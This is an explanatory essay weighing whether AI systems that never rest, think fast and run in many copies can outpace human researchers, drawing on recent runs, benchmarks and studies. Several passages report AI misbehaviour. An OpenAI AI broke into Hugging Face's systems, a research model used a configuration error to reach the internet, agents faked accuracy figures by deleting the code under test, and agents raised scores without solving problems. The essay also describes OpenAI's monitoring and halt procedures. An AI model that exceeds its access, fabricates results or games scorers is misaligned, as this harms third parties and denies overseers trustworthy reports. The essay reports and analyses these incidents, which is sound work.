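# Whether tireless AI systems can produce new mathematics and model architectures faster than people

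## The argument from tirelessness and what it would have to show

The argument from tirelessness is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will discover new mathematics, and better designs for AI systems, faster than people do because machines need no sleep, food or rest. People who make it usually add that machines think faster than humans and that anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a good machine researcher. Versions of the argument go back to the 1960s, but nobody could test them until recently. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, and AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their own programming and research.

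### Some terms

A **language model** is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. With further training on instructions and on problems with known answers, it can hold a conversation, write code or work through a proof. It writes in **output tokens**, units of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. Because it also reasons in tokens, tokens per second is the closest thing to a measure of how fast it thinks.

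An **agent** is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools, run code and act on the results. It can work on one task for hours, whereas a chatbot stops after one answer. **Copies** are simultaneous runs of the same model.

Language models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. A network's **architecture** is the set of operations it performs and how they connect. Today's leading models all use some form of the Transformer architecture. A **training run** sets the adjustable numbers by repeatedly feeding the network data, measuring its errors and changing the numbers slightly to reduce them. A small run may finish in minutes, while a run for a leading model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

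Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. People still have to judge whether the theorem as written in Lean is the one they meant.

### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the argument looks like this:

1. Machines can do research work.
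2. Machines can do that work without rest, faster than people, and in many copies at once.
3. More research work means more discovery.
4. Therefore machines will make discoveries faster than people.

The reasoning is valid only if "research work" means the same thing in every premise. Suppose machines can write code and test ideas but cannot tell a good question from a dull one. Their tirelessness then produces more code and more tests, but not more good questions. Premise 3 would have to hold for code and tests alone, which is a much stronger claim than most people have in mind when they accept it. A critic can therefore grant that machines do useful work and never tire, and still reject premise 3.

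### Where the argument comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

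Good's machine discovers more because it thinks better, not because it is tireless. He expected computers to reach perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but still judged that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many components working at once. He also conjectured that sleep lets the brain consolidate the day's experience, and that an ultraintelligent machine might likewise benefit from "periods of comparative rest", with the power left on. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against his claim about what such a machine would do if built.

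The emphasis on speed is clearest in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence, a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the book's example of a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain). The emulation would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times human speed, and would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day if it ran at a million times human speed.

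Bostrom's numbers illustrate a definition and are not measurements. The definition also includes premise 1, because a speed superintelligence can by definition do everything a human mind can, whereas a language model might not be able to. Bostrom's example also points to a problem for research. To the fast mind, a friend's falling teacup seems to take hours to reach the carpet, and an experiment in the outside world would seem slow in the same way.

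Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's reasoning into numbered premises and pointed out that an intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, and the reverse. Chalmers also notes that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers, which is the argument from copies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives that argument a modern form. An AI system's owner can copy its memory state along with its code, so the new copy starts out knowing what the old one had learned, unlike a researcher newly hired by a university.

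The simplest form of the argument, that AI systems don't need rest, appears mostly in popular writing. Sachs (2026) writes in *AI researchers are coming*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that AI systems are tireless, read papers in seconds, don't complain about overtime and cost far less than a human researcher, which could mean more results in less time.

AI developers now base the argument more on how research gets done. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark observe that big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. They argue that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is good at this kind of work, so progress should speed up even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, because each human researcher can steer far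 more work than before.

Good had made a similar argument about chess. He wrote that people have the advantage in imagination, but that much of that imagination reduces to routine, and ideas that require real inspiration from an amateur are routine for a master. If the same is true of research, premise 1 covers a lot more than it seems to. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and much of its evidence comes from inside the company. Still, its essay includes the main objection to its case, which is that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

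### Three meanings of "faster"

The word "faster" in the conclusion can mean any of the following:

- **More results per year.** Somebody counts theorems, papers or designs, and the count goes up.
- **Less time to a given result.** A particular proof, or a model of a particular quality, arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.
- **A faster-moving field.** Mathematics or AI research as a whole advances more in a year than it used to. This is the pace of progress.

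The number of papers can grow much faster than a field progresses. Suppose a small field produces 100 papers a year, and its referees have time to read 120 carefully. If a machine adds another 900, the referees can read only 20 more than before. If researchers build only on checked work, the field speeds up by a fifth at most. It could even slow down if the machine's papers are worse than the human ones and the referees choose papers at random, because most of the good work would then go unread.

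Some people who build such systems have a similar worry. The AI Scientist, first released in 2024 by the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, takes a machine-learning topic from first idea through experiments to a finished paper and an automated review. Its developers include a researcher at the Vector Institute. According to the institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), they warn that large numbers of plausible-looking papers could overwhelm peer review, which is already under strain. Vernor Vinge had a broader version of the worry in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought technical progress without superhuman intellect would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

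To compare how quickly AI systems and people reach a result, the result has to be the same. Sachs reports that independent researchers who tested the 2024 AI Scientist estimated that it did in 3.5 hours what would take an unmotivated undergraduate at least 20 hours. But its papers were about as good as that student's, with incomplete sections and some invented numbers, so we can infer little from the comparison about how long a good paper would take.

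A newer version did better. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The Vector Institute says that people chose the most promising work at each major stage, and that none of the three papers came close to the main conference's standard.

### What researchers do all day

Mathematicians and neural network designers go through much the same steps, though rarely in a neat order. The two fields differ in what each step requires.

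| Step | Mathematician | Designer of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Looks for an open problem that matters and seems within reach. Thought only. | Looks for a weakness in current models, such as the cost of reading long documents. Thought only, though earlier experiments guide it. |
| Have an idea | Tries a known method in a new place, or invents a new object. Thought only. | Proposes a new operation or a new way to connect existing ones. Thought only. |
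| Test it | Works through small cases and hunts for a counterexample. Mostly thought, sometimes a computer search. | Trains one network with the change and one without, then compares them. A machine must run. |
| Check it | Goes through the proof line by line, or writes it in Lean. Thought, plus a computer run if Lean is involved. | Repeats the comparison with other data and larger networks. A machine must run, usually for longer. |
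| Explain it | Writes the paper and answers colleagues' questions. Thought, and other people's time. | The same, and often releases the code. |

A very fast thinker could get through most of the mathematician's column at its own speed, but it would have to wait for a training run at two steps in the designer's column. Good likewise expected the design of an ultraintelligent machine to take experiment as well as speculation and theory. So the argument from tirelessness should, other things equal, be stronger for mathematics than for architectures.

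Both columns need a qualification. "Thought only" means that a human needs no equipment beyond perhaps a blackboard, but a language model needs chips to think. Those chips cost money and may also be wanted for experiments.

Anthropic says Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The company tried to measure a modest form of that judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 was judged to have chosen better 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

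Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because Anthropic picked moments where the human had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The trend is informative, but the test does not show that Claude matches a good researcher. The test also covers only choosing the next step in an investigation that a person had already picked, which is much easier than choosing what to investigate.

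### Which evidence tests which premise

Premise 1, that machines can do research work, has to be judged by the proofs and architectures machines have found and by how well agents perform when people leave them alone with a research task for hours or days. A single proof of an open problem is enough to show that machines can do some research, but showing how much they can do requires a record of their results on many problems, including the failures.

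The evidence for premise 2 is mostly engineering data, such as hours of operation, tokens per second and the number of copies a given stock of chips can run. These figures are relatively easy to get, but they measure effort, so a machine that spends all night on a hopeless approach can still score very well.

Premise 3, that more research work means more discovery, is the hardest to test and probably matters most. Evidence on checking, the length of experiments and the supply of computing power bears on it, as does the history of human science, in which the number of scientists has grown enormously. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a set of online reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, one commenter used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists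 grew by about as much. He attributed the decline to the way science is organized, which he said leaves it unable to absorb most of what it produces. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the problems had become harder. He said the early graphene experiments, including one of his own, were simple, and every one since had been harder.

These numbers come from forum comments and shouldn't be relied on. But the disagreement matters, because the two explanations have different implications for AI. If a field is limited by its capacity to absorb results, a million extra researchers would achieve little unless the reading and sorting of results also improved. If the easy problems have run out, extra researchers would still help, but with diminishing returns. Sachs also cites a worry from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly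 Crockett that AI systems would favour the kind of research that suits AI and so produce a "monoculture of science". A thousand copies of a system that all favour the same kinds of problems may achieve less than a thousand researchers would.

The evidence needed to support the conclusion depends on which sense of "faster" is being claimed. Counts of papers or lines of code can show only that there are more results per year. To show that a given result takes less time, researchers have to time the same work with and without AI and hold the quality fixed. To show that a whole field is moving faster, they have to measure it over several years and separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as bigger budgets. Good's intelligence explosion also requires better AI to feed back into faster research, but the argument from tirelessness can succeed without that.

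## How much working without rest, thinking faster and running many copies each add

The three advantages in premise 2 (no rest, faster thinking and many copies) multiply, so it is easy to get an enormous number without noticing where most of it came from. The advantages differ greatly in size, and this kind of arithmetic gives only orders of magnitude.

### Hours

A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour job. Holidays raise the ratio slightly, to about 4.4 for a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

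Better AI cannot raise this number, because a week has only 168 hours. The number is probably too high, since the ratio is only 2.8 against a researcher who works 60 hours a week, and mathematicians keep thinking about a problem when they are away from their desks. Four or five people working in shifts can also cover the whole week already, although each would have to pick up where the last one stopped. That is easy enough when the work is operating a telescope, but hard when it is finishing a proof someone else has started.

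A machine's owner would also lose less work to rest than an employer of people does. An employer can't use a mathematician's brain for other work while the mathematician sleeps. If an AI agent had to stop for sixteen hours a day, its owner could run a different agent on the same chips in the meantime. The first task would take longer, but the total amount of work would stay the same as long as the chips were always busy.

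### Speed

A large OpenAI run from September 2026 gives a rough figure for speed. Agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and found a proof that the equations can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group involved on the order of 10,000 agents at once, the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens.

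If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote an average of about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 1,850 words a minute. That is about seven times as fast as an adult reads (roughly 250 words a minute) and 46 times as fast as an adult types (roughly 40). The average includes any time an agent spent waiting for code to run, so the model was presumably faster while it was writing.

Tokens are a poor unit of thought. A person can stare at a diagram for ten minutes, see why an approach must fail, and write nothing down. A language model might need 20,000 tokens of trial calculation to reach the same conclusion. A better model that reached it in 500 tokens would look forty times less productive by token count. Tokens also differ in value, yet a closing bracket adds as much to the count as part of a proof's key idea.

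The Navier–Stokes agents wrote the equivalent of nearly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read them, but that reading time doesn't measure how much thought the proof contains. The agents' 88 hours can't be compared with a human time either, because no unaided person had solved the problem.

### Copies

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 440 work-years in under four days.

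Working without rest added little in the same run. On a 40-hour week, the agents would have needed 2.2 weeks, so not resting saved less than twelve days. A single agent that never rested would have needed about 100 years to put in the same hours. Measured by effort, working without rest is clearly the smallest of the three factors, and running many copies is by far the largest.

The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is high. OpenAI began with agents spread over several problems and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes after a group had settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. That took the group about 50 hours. If the full 10,000 agents worked only for the remaining 38 hours, the total falls to 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 work-years. Each agent's speed then rises to about 95 tokens a second, because the number of tokens stays the same. The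 correction somewhat lowers the estimated contribution of copying and raises that of speed, but doesn't change how the factors rank.

The Euler result took far fewer agents. Nearly 100 worked on it, for a total of at most 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half work-years. The two runs were on different problems, so we can't use them to measure how much a hundred times as many agents would help on the same problem.

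### The parallel penalty

Adding workers rarely increases output in proportion. Two researchers may try the same idea without knowing it, or one may have to wait for the other's result. They also spend time telling each other what they have found. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour. An agent trying to read all of them would have had to read about 30,000 an hour.

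Economists who model research often write this loss as an exponent. If one worker produces one unit of output, N workers side by side produce

output = N^λ

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice as many workers produce twice as much. At λ = 0.5 doubling the workers raises output by 41%, and at λ = 0.3 by 23%. The values of λ in this table are illustrative:

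| Copies | Output at λ = 1 | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 |

With a heavy penalty (λ = 0.3), 10,000 copies count as 16. That is still more than the 4.2 from working without rest, which would add more than copying only if λ fell below about 0.16. It is less certain whether speed or copying adds more. If a machine thinks 46 times as fast as a person, its speed adds more than 10,000 copies do at λ = 0.3.

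Speed and long hours also help where extra copies don't. Suppose a proof needs a hundred steps, and each step can begin only when the previous one is finished. A machine that thinks ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time. Ten copies may finish no sooner than one, unless each step involves trying several alternatives.

λ therefore depends on the work. It should be close to 1 when a problem splits into many independent cases, and much lower when all further progress depends on one idea.

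### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model also share their training, and so probably their blind spots. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the copies all make the same mistake at the same point, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Similarly, a company that hired only duplicates of its best engineer would gain a lot from the first few, but even a thousand of them would all overlook the same problems.

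The ten-thousandth copy of an AI system is as good as the first, while an employer who hires 10,000 people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Copies can also behave differently from one another, because language models normally generate text with some randomness and whoever runs them can give them different instructions.

OpenAI did this in the Navier–Stokes run. The official statement of the problem has four versions, and OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others to disprove it. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

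Hedging like this uses chips on groups sent in unproductive directions. It also means some of the variety came from the people running the system. OpenAI reported no comparison run with fewer agents, or with the same instructions for all of them, so we can't tell from its success how large the penalty was.

An earlier and much smaller experiment did include a comparison. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a server where teams of agents post their papers and read each other's. Each team, called a laboratory, read the literature, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The task was to find better ways of prompting a small language model, GPT-4o mini, so that it would solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. It solved 70.2% of them at the start.

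| | One laboratory | Three in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Total cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Papers before reaching 76.2% | 23 | 7 |

The extra laboratories added very little to final accuracy. Tripling the spending raised the gain from 8.0 to 9.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.17. But the extra laboratories greatly shortened the time needed to reach a given result. If the seven papers are seven from each laboratory, the three had written about 21 in total when they reached 76.2%, close to the single laboratory's 23. They did about the same total work in roughly a third of the time, so there was hardly any penalty and λ was about 1.

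Neither estimate is very reliable. Percentage points probably get harder to gain as accuracy rises, which would make 0.17 too low, and the estimate of 1 is based on one milestone in one parallel run. Luck also affected the results, since three further single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%. But the gap between the two estimates still shows that extra copies can produce a result much sooner while doing little to change how far the research eventually gets.

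Access to earlier papers also mattered. A single laboratory that could not consult its own stalled at a little under 74% after about ten papers. The parallel laboratories could read each other's finished papers but had no common plan, and Schmidgall and Moor report that the laboratories sometimes duplicated work. The better methods were mostly variations on existing ones, as a critic of identical copies would expect, but one laboratory working alone also produced such variations.

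The agents also made up some of their results. Sometimes the software that repaired broken code deleted the method under test and printed plausible accuracy figures in its place. People had to check the code and its output by hand before Schmidgall and Moor could report any accuracy figures. The models in this experiment are old, but three laboratories still produce three times as many papers for people to check as one does.

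### What machines use instead of food and sleep

Running an agent takes chips and electricity, and both cost money. On a call with reporters, OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

An outside estimate agrees with this. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual cost could be quite different, because it used an unreleased model and its public prices differ from its computing costs.

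By these figures, an agent-hour costs about $7 and a work-year of 2,000 agent-hours about $15,000, far less than a researcher's salary. Copies are cheap by this comparison only if an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's, which the run did not show. A fair price for the discovery should also include some of the 170 billion tokens used on other problems, including the other open Millennium Prize Problems, for which OpenAI reported no solutions.

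It isn't clear that the problem needed so many copies. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had solved three closely related, somewhat simpler problems. They used AI models such as Claude and Codex and, by Willison's account, had worked for almost a year. OpenAI's much larger effort took under four days to get from its first agents to a full solution. The comparison is loose, since the problems differ and both sides used AI, but it fits the idea that spending money on copies mostly saves time.

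Machines also lose working time to supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors that watch agents for unauthorized access and other dangerous behaviour. The company estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If they run on the same chips as the agents, they take up about a sixth of the chips' capacity, or 28 hours of a 168-hour week. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, it pages OpenAI's staff, so some of them have to be on call whenever the agents are running. They are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

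In 2026 safety concerns also led AI companies to stop some of the work altogether. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In its research clusters, OpenAI then paused all runs of its leading models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, but a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August.

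OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

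Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest. Even if all of a company's agents had been idle for six weeks of the year, they would still have worked about 3.9 times as many hours as a person, so pauses of this length barely reduce the advantage in hours.

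The training pauses postponed better models but left existing ones free to work, whereas OpenAI's restrictions on running code and using tools stopped agents directly. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new leading model to build that model's successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The rule as UNN describes it would delay a new model's work on AI design but not on mathematics.

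## What happens when AI agents are left to work for hours or days

An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, but the extra hours help only if its work late in a run is about as good as its work at the start. Its work can decline because the text and files it works from can get worse during the run, even though the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

### What goes wrong in a long run

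A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its **context window**. An agent that works for days reads and writes far more than that, so its software has to replace older text with summaries. If a summary leaves out an instruction from the first day, the agent will probably stop following it.

Small errors also compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, its chance of getting through n steps is p^n. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. The formula assumes the agent never notices a mistake. If it catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, p effectively rises to 0.999, and the chance of getting through 500 steps becomes 61%.

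An agent may also keep retrying an idea that failed, because it has lost the record of the failure or can't come up with anything else. When a scorer judges the work, the agent may find a way to raise the score without solving the problem, and a longer search gives it more chances to do so.

Some of these failures come from the length of the run, and others from poor judgement. A rough test is whether a fresh copy of the agent, put in the same position with a clear statement of the task, would make the same mistake. If it wouldn't, the long run caused the mistake, and better memory or a restart should help. If the fresh copy would also fail, the agent lacks a skill that the work needs, and running it for longer won't help.

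### Why people overtook agents on RE-Bench

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems with automatic scorers. Human experts and AI agents attempted them under the same time limits. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so neither side worked that long without a break.

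METR found in its later tests that agents often write working code in one go and need to look up less than people do, which explains their early lead. A person may spend most of the first two hours reading the existing code.

The agents may stagnate later because they run out of ideas. Suppose there are thirty ways to improve a program. An agent can find only six of them, at ten minutes each, while a person can find all thirty but needs 90 minutes for each. After two hours the agent leads by six to one. The person catches up after nine hours and leads by 21 to six after 32 hours. These numbers are invented, but they produce curves that cross as METR's did. The agent in this example never gets tired, but it has found every improvement it can by the end of the first hour.

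The models tested in RE-Bench are now two years old, and newer ones would do much better. The crossover still matters for whether tireless AI can outpace people, because it shows that a big lead over a short period need not grow when both sides get more time.

### Time horizons

METR's better-known measure is the **time horizon**, the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays experts in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from how long the task takes people.

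The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, a model whose 50% horizon is 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. With β = 0.5 it is only 45 minutes. Both values of β are for illustration.

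The gap matters because research usually involves many tasks in sequence. If a project needs five tasks in a row and the agent can't tell when it has failed one, a 50% success rate on each gives about a 3% chance of getting all five right, and an 80% rate gives about 33%. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin makes a related complaint about how people read METR's chart. He points out that the 80% figures improve at a similar rate to the 50% ones but are much lower.

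The 50% horizons have grown very quickly. Most of these values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | OpenAI | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | 3 hours |
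| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (METR's reading of May 2026) | Anthropic | roughly 16 hours |

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

The last rows of the table are much less certain than the first. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit. Lee reports that the confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements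 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that elsewhere difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of doublings could partly reflect a stretch of the scale where each doubling adds little difficulty.

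Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how long an agent can keep working. A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people or copies of an agent could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

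Many failures seem to have little to do with stamina. A GPT-5 agent made six attempts at each of a set of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main problem, results would have been mixed on nearly every task.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and automatic scorers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR's experts also came to each task without background knowledge, so they probably took longer than someone who did that work every day, which makes the horizons look longer than they would if regular employees had been timed instead.

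By November 2026 METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

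The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have made far too much of the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data from inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. He also says that OpenAI's own 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His objection is strongest against using the chart to predict when AI will do a year of research alone. It doesn't undermine the more limited finding that models have become much better at well-specified technical tasks.

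### Whether agents learn from experience

People usually get better at a subject over years of work, but an AI agent's model doesn't learn while it works. The agent can use what it picked up earlier only through the text and files it has kept. This weakens the expectation that a tireless machine would gain experience faster than a person.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much it helps an agent to keep its work from earlier tasks. They gave agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or predicting a category from a table of data. One agent kept its conversation, code and results from one task to the next. Another, running the same model, started each task without them. Each agent had 30 minutes per task and could submit any number of solutions, but it saw no scores from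 the hidden test data and had to pick one solution as its final answer. Qin and colleagues tested five models on nine families of tasks.

They put every result on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured both the final answer and the speed of the search. For speed, they averaged the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. Suppose two agents both reach 80 points with their first solution, one after 5 minutes and the other after 20, and neither improves on it. The first averages about 67 points and the second about 27.

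| Model | Final score with no memory | Gain in search speed from memory | Gain in final score from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |

Memory made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better answers. The agents with memory were ahead by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. The gains and losses of under one point may well be due to chance, since three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by up to 0.75 points, and Qin and colleagues ran the other comparisons only once.

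Most of the advantage from memory came from a quicker or better start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with memory, which is nearly a third of the time limit. When Qin and colleagues measured time from the first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score, the gain disappeared for every model. The agents had kept code and habits that helped them start, but they did not become better at improving their solutions.

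Memory was sometimes harmful. In one test, the agents started fresh but received written notes from earlier tasks, and some very specific notes led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. Experienced researchers can get stuck in the same way.

The tests covered only five tasks in a row, with half an hour for each. Longer sequences might show more learning, because on the artificial tasks, which Qin and colleagues had built to share a common structure, experience gave most models a larger speed advantage on later tasks than on the first. But when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 and 60 minutes per task on one of those sequences, experience improved the final result less as the time limit grew. The evidence so far is that experience saves an agent time at the start of a job, which also limits what a company gains by copying an experienced agent's memory into a new one.

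### Long runs with a scorer

Agents do best over long periods when they have a scorer to check whether each attempt worked. In the simplest setup, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized as "autoresearch", an agent repeatedly changes a training program, tests it and keeps the change if the score improves.

Anthropic tried a more ambitious version on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Success is measurable, because researchers can compare the student with an identical model trained on correct answers:

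performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code through a forum and shared storage. The agents chose their own experiments and could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they wanted. After five days and a combined 800 hours, they reached a score of 0.97, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23.

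This result is striking, but the people had less time and less freedom than the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, if anyone with $18,000 can buy 800 hours of work in five days, that is the kind of advantage tirelessness is supposed to give AI systems.

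The agents needed human help to use those hours well. When Wen and colleagues gave all nine the same open instructions, they converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. This looks like a failure of judgement, since it happened quickly and the agents could all read what the others were doing. When each agent started with a different rough research direction, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing gave worse results.

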